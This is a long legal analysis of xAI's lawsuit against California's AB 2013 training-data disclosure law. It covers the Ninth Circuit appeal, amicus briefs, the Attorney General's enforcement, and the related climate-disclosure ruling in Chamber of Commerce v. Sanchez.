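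A facial claim might not have helped xAI much. Courts are generally reluctant to let a company argue that a law is unclear about others when it plainly covers the company itself, and AB 2013 plainly covers xAI as the developer of Grok. A facial claim would mainly have let xAI argue that the law's core phrase, "high-level summary", is too vague for anyone to apply.

xAI did have one concrete question of its own, which was whether the summary it posted in December complies with the law. If California's lawyers can't say whether that document is detailed enough, xAI will have better evidence of vagueness than any hypothetical could provide. If they say that it is, the company's property claim will be very hard to sustain.

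## The argument that courts are becoming the regulator

By early December 2026, neither Bernal nor Bonta had said publicly whether the summaries from xAI, OpenAI or Anthropic are detailed enough. Jason Loring, a partner at the law firm Jones Walker, titled his 23 March article *When Courts Become the Regulator*, which suggests that judges will end up deciding such questions.

The title fits Loring's article rather badly, because only the first of his three points concerns courts. He thinks litigation is setting the outer limits of what AI transparency laws may require. He also thinks California is building "a governance ecosystem, not a single statute" by combining disclosure duties, an AI programme in the Attorney General's office and investigations of particular companies, and he calls this new infrastructure the "more consequential story". Finally, he tells companies to comply now, because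 the duty applies while the case continues, perhaps for years.

### What a court can and can't settle

There is good reason to expect judges to fill the gaps in AB 2013. The statute leaves key terms such as "high-level summary" undefined and doesn't tell any agency to define them. Before the law took effect, the law firm Crowell & Moring asked in an alert whether a phrase such as "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough. When nobody is responsible for answering such a question, the first binding answer usually comes from a lawsuit.

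Federal law doesn't settle how to weigh transparency against secrecy either. Congress dropped a proposal to ban state regulation of AI, and Bonta later opposed a Federal Communications Commission inquiry into overriding state AI laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. Goodwin expects developers to bring similar constitutional claims against similar state laws, which would make judges weigh the two repeatedly.

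Simpson, whose IAPP analysis is the most pessimistic about transparency laws, thinks the case could set a precedent that "invalidates or, at the very least, defangs" them across the country. Simpson argues that these laws matter more than they used to because the political will to regulate AI in other ways seems to be fading. But a Ninth Circuit ruling would bind courts only in the western states, so a national precedent would have to come from the Supreme Court.

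Bernal's March ruling counts against Loring's title. xAI asked him several questions about the statute's meaning, and he left the hardest for later because he had so little evidence. He has since paused the case in his court until the appeal ends, as Popular AI reported. That will also delay the evidence he asked for.

Even a final ruling would settle less than a regulation. If the Ninth Circuit held that California can't make xAI name its data suppliers, developers still wouldn't know whether "public internet data" is an adequate description of a source. A federal judge could interpret the statute to answer that, but California's courts have final authority on California law, and Bonta could bring an enforcement case there. An as-applied victory would also directly protect only xAI. Other developers could cite the reasoning but would need their own court orders.

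Litigation does produce guidance by making the state's lawyers explain what a law requires. In *Stolfi*, Oregon's lawyer gave the judges an example of a satisfactory answer, and Koh relied on it. California's lawyers have now told the Ninth Circuit that AB 2013 calls for high-level descriptions. If Bonta later demanded a list of websites, a developer would quote that statement to him. The statement is still much vaguer than a regulation, and it comes from the Attorney General's office rather than the judges.

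### The Attorney General's AI programme

On 17 February, two weeks before the March order, Bonta said in an interview that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) also reported that he warned against giving Congress sole authority over AI because of its record of gridlock.

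Loring thinks the programme matters because AB 2013 has no enforcement clause, so its effect depends on whether the office is able and willing to enforce it. He is right about ability, because an ordinary consumer lawyer can see that a summary omits the dates of collection but would need to know how developers train models to see that "billions of tokens" is implausibly low.

The California Legislature's stalled *Senate Bill No. 69* (2025) gives some idea of what that expertise costs. It would have required the Attorney General to set up an AI team, recruit or train legal and technical staff, and publish an annual report from July 2027. The state's Justice Department estimated that it would need 28 staff and outside consultants, at $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year after that. It said it couldn't carry out the bill without new money, according to a California Legislature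 analysis. For comparison, the governor's 2025–26 budget proposed a total of $3.8 million for the department to implement 13 new laws, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2025).

A committee held SB 69 back in August 2025, though Reuters reported in February that legislators were still considering a bill of this kind. Unless one passes, a later Attorney General could shrink or drop the programme. SB 69 would have paid for people able to judge a summary, but it wouldn't have required the office to define anything in AB 2013 or set a standard for them to apply.

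### The Grok inquiry and the OpenAI lawsuit

The investigation Loring mentions concerns sexualised images. In late December 2025 and early January, Grok users had the model "undress" women and children in ordinary photographs. Bonta announced an inquiry on 14 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). On 16 January he ordered xAI to stop and gave it five days to confirm the steps it was taking to address the problem. xAI asked Bernal for an injunction against AB 2013 the same day.

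The letter accused xAI of breaking California laws on child sexual abuse material and on sexual images made or shared without consent. It also cited the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). It did not cite AB 2013. The UCL is the only legal link between the two disputes, and a loose one, because California can use it against almost any unlawful business practice.

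xAI said in January that it had added measures to refuse requests for sexualised images of real people. In February Bonta said that his office was still talking to xAI, and that the company still let paying subscribers generate some sexualised content. He told Reuters that stopping now would not excuse what the company had already done.

Little seems to have happened in public since. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies over the images, going to court before California did. That day, Barmann (2026) wrote in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* that there had been no update on California's inquiry since January, which overlooks the February interview.

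Bonta moved faster against OpenAI. His office was already investigating an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, when it served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. He sued in mid-November. According to the California Department of Justice's *Read the California DOJ Weekly Newsletter* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that this made the attack foreseeable. The state's claims are public nuisance and violation of the UCL.

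The OpenAI case is about security, but it supports Loring's argument better than the Grok inquiry does. The UCL is also the expected route for enforcing AB 2013, and Bonta has now shown that he will use it against one of the largest AI developers.

### Enforcement of AB 2013 itself

Sokhansanj wrote in January that Attorney General Bonta had not issued guidance on AB 2013 or started to enforce it. On 30 November, Popular AI still described an enforcement action as something a developer "could face". As of early December 2026, Bonta does not appear to have announced any action or published any guidance under the law.

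His office may still have acted privately. It could have written to developers about weak summaries, and such letters often stay confidential unless a lawsuit follows. When the office announced the OpenAI subpoena, it said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). That description is broad enough to include AB 2013.

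Still, Loring had no basis for writing in March that the law was "being actively enforced" and that enforcement "continues" after the denial of the injunction. The denial left California free to begin enforcing the law. The difference matters to a company deciding how much to publish, because an enforcement record would show what the state considers inadequate.

### Whether the parts work together

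In Loring's account, the summaries create a record, the Attorney General's experts evaluate it, and investigators act when a disclosure or a company's conduct is inadequate. The Grok inquiry is a fair test of this account because xAI has posted a summary and the same office is investigating the company. An investigator might well want to know whether xAI trained its image generator on sexual images, but the summary is little help because it names only broad groups of sources, such as public internet data.

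Virginia's lawsuit shows that published system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, do help. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reported that the complaint quotes the companies' published prompts. These instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean that someone is underage. Both states also drew heavily on investigations by journalists.

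Loring is right that a company's own publications can become evidence against it. But the prompts were useful because they contained the exact instructions, and a statement that a model learned from "public internet data" would rarely give a state's lawyers anything as specific.

In an investigation, Bonta could subpoena a developer's internal list of datasets and compare it with the posted summary. If the summary said that the developer had licensed all its data and the list included unlicensed data, the state could allege deception as well as a breach of AB 2013. That case would be easier to explain to a judge than an argument about how general a "high-level" summary may be.

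### Who sets the standard in practice

A small developer may want to know whether it can describe its main source as "publicly available internet data". Neither Bernal nor Bonta has published an answer, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all posted broad descriptions of this kind. The law firm Davis+Gilbert counts Google among the companies that posted documentation by 1 January, "with varying degrees of detail", and describes these companies as complying. A cautious lawyer would probably tell the developer to use a similarly broad description.

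This makes the large developers the closest thing AB 2013 has had to a regulator in 2026. The arrangement is awkward because they have a strong incentive to keep the standard low, and they wrote their summaries without knowing whether the state would accept them. Sokhansanj pointed out that the Attorney General might accept such summaries implicitly as well as explicitly. The longer Bonta leaves the summaries unchallenged, the harder it will be for him to persuade a judge that the law plainly requires more.

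Copying them still carries some risk, because the state's silence isn't approval and the UCL gives it four years to sue. Bonta or a successor could challenge a summary from January 2026 as late as the end of 2029. In a separate alert after the November 2026 elections, Crowell said it expected state attorneys general to increase enforcement in 2027.

The Attorney General best fits the description of a regulator. He can publish guidance, choose a weak summary to challenge, or negotiate a settlement that other developers would treat as a model. Judges can only respond to the cases that he and the companies bring, and although they can block excessive demands, they can't make him ask for more.

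### What companies should do meanwhile

Loring writes that the "compliance window" is narrowing and advises companies to trace where their training data came from and prepare summaries now. If anything, he understates the urgency, because the window closed on 1 January for systems already on the market.

His advice on how much detail to disclose is inconsistent. He warns that being prepared means more than "assembling a general description", then cites OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that compliant disclosure is achievable. But OpenAI's 260-word disclosure is a general description. If it complies, a company needs little more than that, and if it doesn't, it can't prove that compliance is achievable.

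Simpson's analysis puts more weight on the risk that the law won't survive, with "much litigation ahead". A company that relied only on Loring's analysis might publish too much, while one that relied only on Simpson's might put off the work. Crowell's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* offers a sensible middle course, which is to complete a draft early enough to find gaps in the company's records and have lawyers assess the trade-secret risk before publishing anything.

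While the law remains unsettled, it makes sense for a company to answer all twelve topics in fairly general terms and keep a much fuller private record, mainly because it can add detail to a summary later but can't make a published secret confidential again. With that record, the company could expand its summary quickly if Bonta objected, and it would have the specific evidence that xAI lacked in March. However, copyright plaintiffs could demand the record in a lawsuit.

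## The appeal: briefs, outside supporters and the November 2026 hearing

xAI appealed on 17 March 2026, thirteen days after Bernal's order, and the case became No. 26-1591 at the Ninth Circuit, according to CAIDP. In its opening brief of 14 May, xAI called the order "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California responded on 15 July, and xAI replied on 4 September.

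The appeal judges only have to decide whether Bernal was wrong to refuse the injunction. They give him some deference on the facts but decide questions of law for themselves. That helps xAI on free speech, where the main disputes are legal ones about whether the summaries are commercial speech and, if so, which test applies. xAI gets no such help on its property claim, because Bernal wanted more specific facts and a party can't normally add evidence on appeal.

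### Whether a training-data summary is commercial speech

xAI argues that commercial speech is only speech that proposes a commercial transaction. A training-data summary doesn't offer to sell anything, so on this definition it would be fully protected speech and AB 2013 would face strict scrutiny. California answers that the law makes developers disclose facts that help people choose between AI models. "That is classic commercial speech," the state wrote, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

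xAI took its definition from *United States v. United Foods*, a 2001 Supreme Court case about making mushroom growers pay for advertising. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) caught it trimming the quotation. xAI told the judges that the Supreme Court had "defined" commercial speech this way, but the opinion has "usually defined", which leaves room for exceptions. xAI can cite other Supreme Court opinions that call proposing a transaction "the test". But a three-judge panel can't adopt that test alone, because the Ninth Circuit accepted in both *X Corp.* and *Stolfi* that some speech outside it is commercial.

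xAI therefore has to explain why *Stolfi* doesn't apply. It points out that Oregon's drug makers report to a state agency, while California's developers must publish the information themselves. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that Oregon's agency publishes the reports anyway. This is only a partial answer, since the agency can withhold trade secrets and AB 2013 has no such safeguard. The group's better reply is that Bernal cited *Stolfi* for a different point, which is that tests designed for advertisements fit compelled disclosures badly. He had also already given xAI credit for the difference by presuming strict scrutiny unless the speech was commercial. Whether a disclosure goes to an agency or the public says little about whether its content is commercial.

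xAI has also described *Stolfi* in a way that hurts its appeal. In its March brief supporting the drug makers at the Supreme Court, xAI complained that the Ninth Circuit now treats compelled disclosures about a company's products as "always" commercial speech. It added that Bernal had "felt bound by" that definition. If xAI is right about *Stolfi*, the appeal panel is bound by it too. xAI had good reason to describe the ruling broadly in March, because it wanted the justices to take the case, and lawyers are free to argue for a narrower reading elsewhere. California can still quote the passage.

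In the same brief, xAI called it a "category error" to apply the Central Hudson test to compelled speech, because the Supreme Court has used that test only for laws that restrict commercial speech. If the Ninth Circuit agreed, a disclosure law that narrowly failed the Zauderer test would go straight to strict scrutiny. A three-judge panel probably can't accept xAI's argument, because in *American Beverage* the full eleven-judge panel read *NIFLA* to mean that courts should consider heightened scrutiny when *Zauderer* doesn't apply, and by heightened scrutiny it meant the Central Hudson test.

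### The return of the bias argument

On appeal, xAI again argues that AB 2013 is partly meant to address "biased" models, and that choosing training data is an editorial judgment. Bernal rejected the bias argument in March because the phrase xAI relied on came from a union.

That answer is now harder to rely on, because California and its supporters have brought up bias themselves, so xAI no longer needs to cite the union's phrase. The state argues that the summaries help people assess where a system's biases or limitations might come from, according to Popular AI. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology quotes an August 2024 Senate staff analysis, which lists as a benefit of the bill that transparency "helps identify and mitigate biases".

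The group's defence is that bias in this setting is a technical fault. Its examples are a model trained only on weekday commutes, which will predict weekend traffic badly, and a diagnostic model trained only on older patients, which may miss life-threatening symptoms in younger ones. These examples work well because they aren't political, but they don't cover a chatbot's answers about immigration or abortion, where people disagree about which answers are biased.

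California should still win this point. AB 2013 leaves readers who suspect bias to judge for themselves from facts such as the data's sources and collection dates. To get strict scrutiny on this ground, xAI would need to show that the state wanted to suppress particular views, and wanting people to know a model's weaknesses is far from that.

### Curiosity or a substantial interest

xAI also argues that the law serves "mere consumer curiosity", which courts don't accept as a substantial interest. According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, the state says that AB 2013 advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency to the public. Put that generally, the interest is vulnerable, because Bernal doubted in March that transparency for its own sake would be enough.

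In its Supreme Court brief, xAI objected that the test becomes circular if informing buyers counts as a substantial interest. Every disclosure informs someone, so every disclosure law would directly advance the state's interest and pass. xAI quoted Brett Kavanaugh, who made a similar criticism in 2014 as an appeals judge. Kavanaugh is now on the Supreme Court, so his view could matter if the case gets there. But that earlier case was about country-of-origin labels on meat, and he voted to uphold them, partly because of their long history. Summaries of AI training data don't have that history.

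Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology tries to avoid this circularity by naming buyers who need the information. A financial adviser has legal duties to clients and may worry that a model learned from confidential market information. A hospital has to protect patients' records. A company that uses AI-generated text could face a copyright claim. These buyers could incur legal liability by choosing the wrong system, so their interest is much more substantial than curiosity about Grok's training data.

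However, the summaries posted so far would help these buyers very little. An adviser who reads that OpenAI obtained data from partners still doesn't know whether any partner supplied inside information. Large customers can also demand details or guarantees when they negotiate a contract. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites promises by Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to cover some customers' intellectual-property liability as proof that buyers face a real risk, but xAI could use the same promises to argue that buyers can protect themselves without AB 2013. Small businesses and individuals have less bargaining power, so California would do better to focus its evidence on them.

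### What a rival could learn from a partial account

On the property claim, California maintains that xAI still hasn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect, Popular AI reports.

This is economically plausible. A developer that spends a year finding an unusual archive loses much of the benefit if competitors can read its name on a website, and if that happens often, fewer developers will search. xAI made the same point to the Supreme Court when it called its training process "the secret sauce" behind its models.

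But xAI has already published a partial account of its sources in its December summary, which it said revealed no trade secrets. The argument in the reply therefore works only if California can demand more than that. Neither side has an incentive to say exactly how much California can demand, because California would weaken the law by calling the summary sufficient, and xAI would weaken its own lawsuit.

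The two sides also disagree about the burden of complying. xAI's complaint predicted that it would be "onerous and economically devastating". Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology responds that xAI has posted a summary and stayed in business, and that the company was recently valued at $250 billion. The valuation is irrelevant because a company's wealth doesn't make it less likely to lose a valuable secret. Courts applying the Zauderer test also consider whether a disclosure rule discourages protected speech, and comparing the burden with the company's value doesn't settle that. The posted summary is better evidence, but it shows only that a very general summary is easy to provide.

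### The ingredient-label brief

California's supporters filed at least four briefs in July. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology wrote the one with the most signatories. Eighteen other organisations, nine scholars and one other individual joined it, according to *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* by Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), who both work for Legal Advocates. The signatories include a voice actors' association, several child-safety campaigns, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

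They ask the Ninth Circuit not only to rule for California but also to hold that AB 2013 survives the Zauderer test, which would replace the tougher test that Bernal imposed. They argue that a training-data summary is "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label", and courts have long allowed states to require labels. They add that developers write the summaries themselves, so a company that fears misleading its customers can include an explanation. Berkeley's phone shops had less freedom because the city supplied the text.

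They also say that xAI has dropped its earlier claim that the disclosures are controversial or not purely factual. If so, xAI has given up its best argument against applying *Zauderer* in this court. Its remaining objection is that the test covers only misleading advertising, which a three-judge panel can't accept after *CTIA*.

The summaries are much less detailed than the food labels they are compared with. American food labels list each ingredient in order of weight, and someone with a nut allergy can rely on them. A summary like OpenAI's is closer to a food label that lists "plants, dairy products and items from suppliers". If California wants the legal benefits of the comparison, it may eventually have to explain why it accepts so much less detail. Demanding as much detail as a food label gives would make xAI's trade-secret claim much stronger.

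The coalition's child-safety argument has the same difficulty. The brief cites 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse found by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and describes this as a 26,362 percent increase from 2024. The percentage is so large because there were only about 13 such videos in 2024, but thousands of them are a serious problem regardless. The brief also cites David Thiel of Stanford, who reported in 2023 that well-known training datasets contained abuse images.

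Whitmer and Rashkovich point out that the public knows about those images only because outside researchers could inspect the dataset. A summary doesn't allow that, but if it named the dataset, a parent or journalist could connect the model with research like Thiel's. None of the large developers' summaries names a dataset, and California's own description of the law suggests that developers may not have to.

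### The other briefs for California

The Knight First Amendment Institute filed its brief on 22 July. It wants governments to have "substantial leeway" to require accurate information about commercial products. It asked the court to affirm Bernal's order only on the First Amendment claim, so its support doesn't cover the property and vagueness claims.

The Knight Institute also argues that transparency laws help people make decisions "as both consumers and citizens". The argument about citizens is awkward for California, because its case for a lenient test depends on the summaries helping people choose a product. When the state's supporters stress democratic debate, they make the summaries look more like the reports in *X Corp.* Still, a summary can inform both buyers and voters, much as a country-of-origin label does.

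The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) filed a joint brief with the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose president is Russell, and other AI researchers. They list problems that undisclosed data can hide and write that these "cannot be reliably assessed from model outputs alone" (quoted in MLex, *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*, 2026).

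One item on their list directly answers xAI's argument that consumers learn more from a model's test results than from its training data. If the training data included the test questions, a problem called benchmark contamination, the model may have scored well because it had already seen them. A buyer who relies on the test results needs to know whether this happened. But AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose it, and nothing in the summaries from xAI, OpenAI or Anthropic would reveal it. The researchers make a strong case that information about training data is valuable, but a weaker one that this law provides it.

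CAIDP gives a better example on its web page about the case. It says that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against a model helping someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done so. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether and why they cleaned their data. A single sentence such as "We removed detailed material on dangerous pathogens" would inform the public and reveal almost nothing to rivals about a developer's sources.

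The Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against monopolies, joined a brief by the AI Coalition of Data Integrity. The institute says disclosure can help identify market concentration as well as copyright problems and bias. It says openness about data is good for competition, and it may well be. But this gives some support to xAI's complaint that the law mainly benefits its competitors.

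### The judges' questions on 18 November

Three Ninth Circuit judges heard the argument. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson brought up what citizens may reasonably want to know, which bears on whether California's interest goes beyond satisfying curiosity. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

Forrest's question is close to the central complaint in xAI's Supreme Court brief, that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limiting principle. xAI gave a list of things that consumers might like to know:

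- how Hermès chooses who may buy a Birkin bag;
- whether Whole Foods really sources its groceries sustainably;
- whether Apple's suppliers follow labour laws;
- how many hours a junior banker at Goldman Sachs works;
- whether a carmaker thinks a rival's SUV is better than its own.

California can answer several of the examples on xAI's list under existing law. The carmaker's view of its rival is an opinion, and the Zauderer test covers only facts. The banker's hours are a fact about the company as an employer and have almost no bearing on what a client buys. "Sustainably" is a matter of judgment, but a state could probably make a grocer name the country where its beef was raised, since American courts have upheld such labels. A rule limited to plain facts about the product would exclude much of xAI's list.

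xAI's brief also mentions a harder example, Coca-Cola's secret formula. The formula is a plain fact about a product, and some buyers would find it useful. Free-speech law offers only modest protection for secrets, and xAI argues that *Stolfi* has made takings claims over them nearly impossible to win. A judge worried about the limits of the state's power might accept AB 2013 only if "high-level" is read to exclude anything like a formula.

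Forrest's question is not a reliable sign that she will side with xAI. Judges often press the side they expect to support because they need a rule they can defend in a written opinion. California would have had to answer this question even before a sympathetic panel.

### What the Ninth Circuit could decide

The panel had not published a decision by 28 November, and the proceedings before Bernal remain paused. The possible rulings differ more in which legal questions they would settle than in their immediate effect on xAI.

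| Ruling | Immediate effect on xAI | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm under the Zauderer test | The duty to publish continues | Summaries like these get the lenient test, leaving xAI little to argue on free speech |
| Affirm under the Central Hudson test | The duty continues | Summaries are probably commercial speech, but twelve topics may still be too many |
| Affirm for lack of evidence | The duty continues | Very little |
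| Reverse and require strict scrutiny | California probably can't enforce the law against xAI for now | Summaries are not commercial speech, and the state needs a compelling interest |
| Reverse on property or vagueness | Depends on the remedy | The state must protect secrets or write a clearer law, with free speech undecided |

California will probably win. *Stolfi* supports treating the summaries as commercial speech, *CTIA* supports the lenient test, and Bernal found no specific trade secret. The people who have publicly forecast this result are not neutral, but their reading of the precedents is sound. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, Rashkovich expected the courts to lean towards California. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the same brief, put xAI's chances at "probably pretty low".

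It is harder to predict which test the judges will use. Transformer reports that California now asks for the most lenient one, Zauderer, which it calls "rational basis". That name makes the test sound easier to pass than it is, since California failed it in *NIFLA* for lack of evidence. If PPC Land was right that the state argued for Central Hudson before Bernal, California is asking for a more lenient test on appeal than it did then. The judges could avoid choosing a test by following Koh's method in *Stolfi*. That would leave open whether Zauderer applies only to laws against deception, one of the two questions Sokhansanj and Arnold hoped the appeal would settle.

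The judges could also rule on only part of the law. A panel troubled by *X Corp.* might block the two topics about purpose and leave the rest in force. xAI would then still have to disclose its sources, the information it most wants to protect.

A complete victory for xAI on free speech wouldn't automatically free OpenAI or Anthropic, because the Supreme Court told federal judges in 2025 that an injunction should generally protect only the parties to the case. Supporters of other disclosure laws worry more about the reasoning in such a ruling. Transformer considers a ruling on property or vagueness less dangerous to those laws.

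Even if xAI won on the property question, California might still be able to enforce the law against it. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that an owner can't block a lawful taking for public use if it can sue for compensation afterwards. xAI would have to show that it had no adequate way to seek compensation from California. Otherwise it might have to publish the secret and then sue for its value.

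If xAI loses, it can ask for a rehearing by eleven judges, petition the Supreme Court, or return to Bernal with better evidence. Bernal would have to follow the panel on the law, but not on factual questions that nobody has yet explored, such as whether anyone uses the summaries. As Sokhansanj and Arnold note, xAI could still win the lawsuit after losing this appeal. The panel could make that much less likely by choosing the Zauderer test.

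## Two other disclosure cases that could change the rules

Nine days before the hearing in xAI's appeal, a different Ninth Circuit panel ruled in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on two California laws that make large companies report on climate change. The judges had to decide which facts about a business count as commercial speech, and xAI's free-speech claim depends on the same question. The Supreme Court is considering whether to review *Stolfi*, the Oregon drug-price decision that best supports California's case.

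### California's climate reporting laws

Senate Bill 253 (SB 253) applies to companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. They must report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. Judge Otis Wright, who heard the case first, described the law's three categories in the Central District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025):

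- Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or directly controls, such as its own boilers.
- Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys.
- Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, including those from suppliers' goods, employees' commutes and customers' use of its products.

The revenue threshold for Senate Bill 261 (SB 261) is $500 million. Every two years, a company above it must post a report on its website about the financial risks it faces from climate change and what it has done to reduce them. The report must follow an international framework that covers governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets.

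Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce challenged both laws on free-speech grounds. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that Wright refused to block either law, finding that both regulate commercial speech. On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit agreed with Wright about Scopes 1 and 2 but not about anything else.

Commentators summarized the ruling in opposite ways. Stempel (2026) reported it for Reuters under the headline *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, while the law firm Morrison Foerster titled its alert *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). Both headlines are defensible. The first reports were due the day after the ruling and covered only Scopes 1 and 2, so companies' immediate duties didn't change.

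### Which test the judges applied to each duty

Writing for the majority, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen classified Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations and "bear on capital transactions" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). She compared the reports to product warnings for investors, since high emissions may signal a risk of lower returns. She also noted that companies don't have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy.

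Nguyen therefore applied intermediate scrutiny to these duties, and they passed. She found that California had a substantial interest in giving investors accurate data and in reducing emissions. She did not decide whether the easier Zauderer test applied, and neither had Koh in *Stolfi*.

Scope 3 reports did not qualify as commercial speech because they concern what other businesses and people do. Applying strict scrutiny, Nguyen assumed that California's interests were compelling but found the duty to report too broad. Suppliers and customers hold the data, so a company would have to collect it from them or estimate it from industry averages. Morrison Foerster explains that she didn't think either method was accurate enough to justify the duty when the state could encourage voluntary reports or produce its own estimates.

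The choice of test mattered a great deal. The Chamber had also proposed state estimates as an alternative to Scope 1 and 2 reports, and Nguyen rejected that argument under intermediate scrutiny. The difference is partly that a company knows its own fuel use better than the state does, but the state also had much less room for error under strict scrutiny.

SB 261 failed for a different reason. It makes companies predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should affect their plans. Nguyen regarded these statements as value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, so she applied strict scrutiny. She found that California could instead have used incentives for voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

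The law firm FBT Gibbons had anticipated this division after the January argument. It reported in *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument* that the judges were testing where to draw the line between standardised data and narrative that depends on judgment.

### Whether the ruling binds the judges in xAI's appeal

*Sanchez* is a published opinion, so on questions of law it binds later three-judge panels in the Ninth Circuit as soon as the court files it. It gives the judges in xAI's case one more reason to reject the company's narrow definition of commercial speech, because an emissions report proposes no transaction. They can still distinguish the case on its facts. Nguyen's conclusions about the evidence carry less weight, because she was reviewing an early record and the trial judge has yet to decide the merits.

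The opinion will stop being binding if the Ninth Circuit agrees to rehear the case with eleven judges. WilmerHale put the deadline for requesting a rehearing at around 23 November. The panel split 2–1 on Scopes 1 and 2. Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked both laws completely, so Nguyen's majority depended on Kiyo Matsumoto, a visiting trial judge from Brooklyn. All three judges agreed that SB 261 was probably unconstitutional, so that conclusion seems more likely to survive.

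### How AB 2013's topics compare

In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit used the word "economic", which fits training data badly. *Sanchez* helps California with this problem. Emissions aren't obviously economic either, but Nguyen treated them as commercial because they can affect an investment. California can argue that training data affects a purchase more directly, since the customer uses the model trained on that data.

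Most AB 2013 topics resemble the permitted duties, but a few don't fit easily.

| AB 2013 topics | Closest climate duty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number and types of data points, purchases and licences, collection period, first use, synthetic data, whether the developer cleaned the data | Scope 1, allowed | Past facts about the developer's own work |
| Sources or owners, copyright, personal information, aggregate consumer information | Scope 2, allowed, with some resemblance to Scope 3 | Facts about material the developer used but other people made |
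| How the data further the system's purpose, why the developer cleaned them | SB 261, blocked, though much milder | Reasons and judgments |

xAI could argue that the second group belongs with Scope 3. Millions of strangers wrote the web pages in a training set, and a developer may not know who owns each page or whose details it contains. Any answer for a very large dataset would be partly an estimate.

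Scope 2 is the better comparison. Those emissions come from a power station someone else owns, but the company bought and used the electricity. A developer likewise obtained the data and trained a model on it. The comparison with Scope 3 would be much stronger if AB 2013 made xAI report how its suppliers had gathered their data, or what customers did with Grok's answers.

The two topics about reasons are harder for California to defend. Explaining "how the datasets further the intended purpose" requires an assessment, and xAI can cite *Sanchez*, a recent decision against compelled assessments. But SB 261 required disclosures about an uncertain future and a divisive public issue, while a developer writing about purpose describes choices it has already made.

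xAI might also argue that these two topics spoil the whole statute. The judges found SB 261 probably unconstitutional in its entirety, even though some of its contents were factual, such as the measures a company had already adopted. This argument is weaker than it looks. SB 261 required a single report about climate risk, and the factual parts described the company's response to that risk. AB 2013's topics don't depend on each other in the same way. A summary without a statement of purpose would still tell readers where the data came from and when the developer collected them.

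The method of publication also helps xAI. SB 261, which failed completely, required companies to publish reports on their own websites, as AB 2013 does, whereas SB 253 requires them to send data to a reporting organisation. But Nguyen's main reasons concerned what the reports contained, and the Scope 3 duty failed even though those figures would have gone to the same organisation.

*Sanchez* makes a split decision in xAI's case more likely. Nguyen judged SB 253 duty by duty and let part of it stand, and the judges in xAI's appeal could do the same with the twelve topics. They would then have to decide whether the invalid part is severable, meaning that the rest can stay in force without it, which is the question Nguyen sent back to Wright. WilmerHale calls this the most consequential open question in the climate case, because Scopes 1 and 2 could be struck down along with Scope 3. California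 courts ask whether the rest of a law works by itself and whether legislators would have passed it anyway. AB 2013 would probably meet that test without its two topics about reasons.

### The evidence California had in the climate case

California brought far more evidence to the climate case than it has yet produced for AB 2013. The state submitted a declaration from CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, which finds climate disclosures valuable in deciding where to invest. Nguyen also credited studies in which mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

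California argued that SB 253 would prevent misleading speech by companies that advertise themselves as green. Nguyen rejected that justification because nothing in the record proved that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people. She also noted that the state had offered no relevant evidence linking Scope 3 reports to lower emissions.

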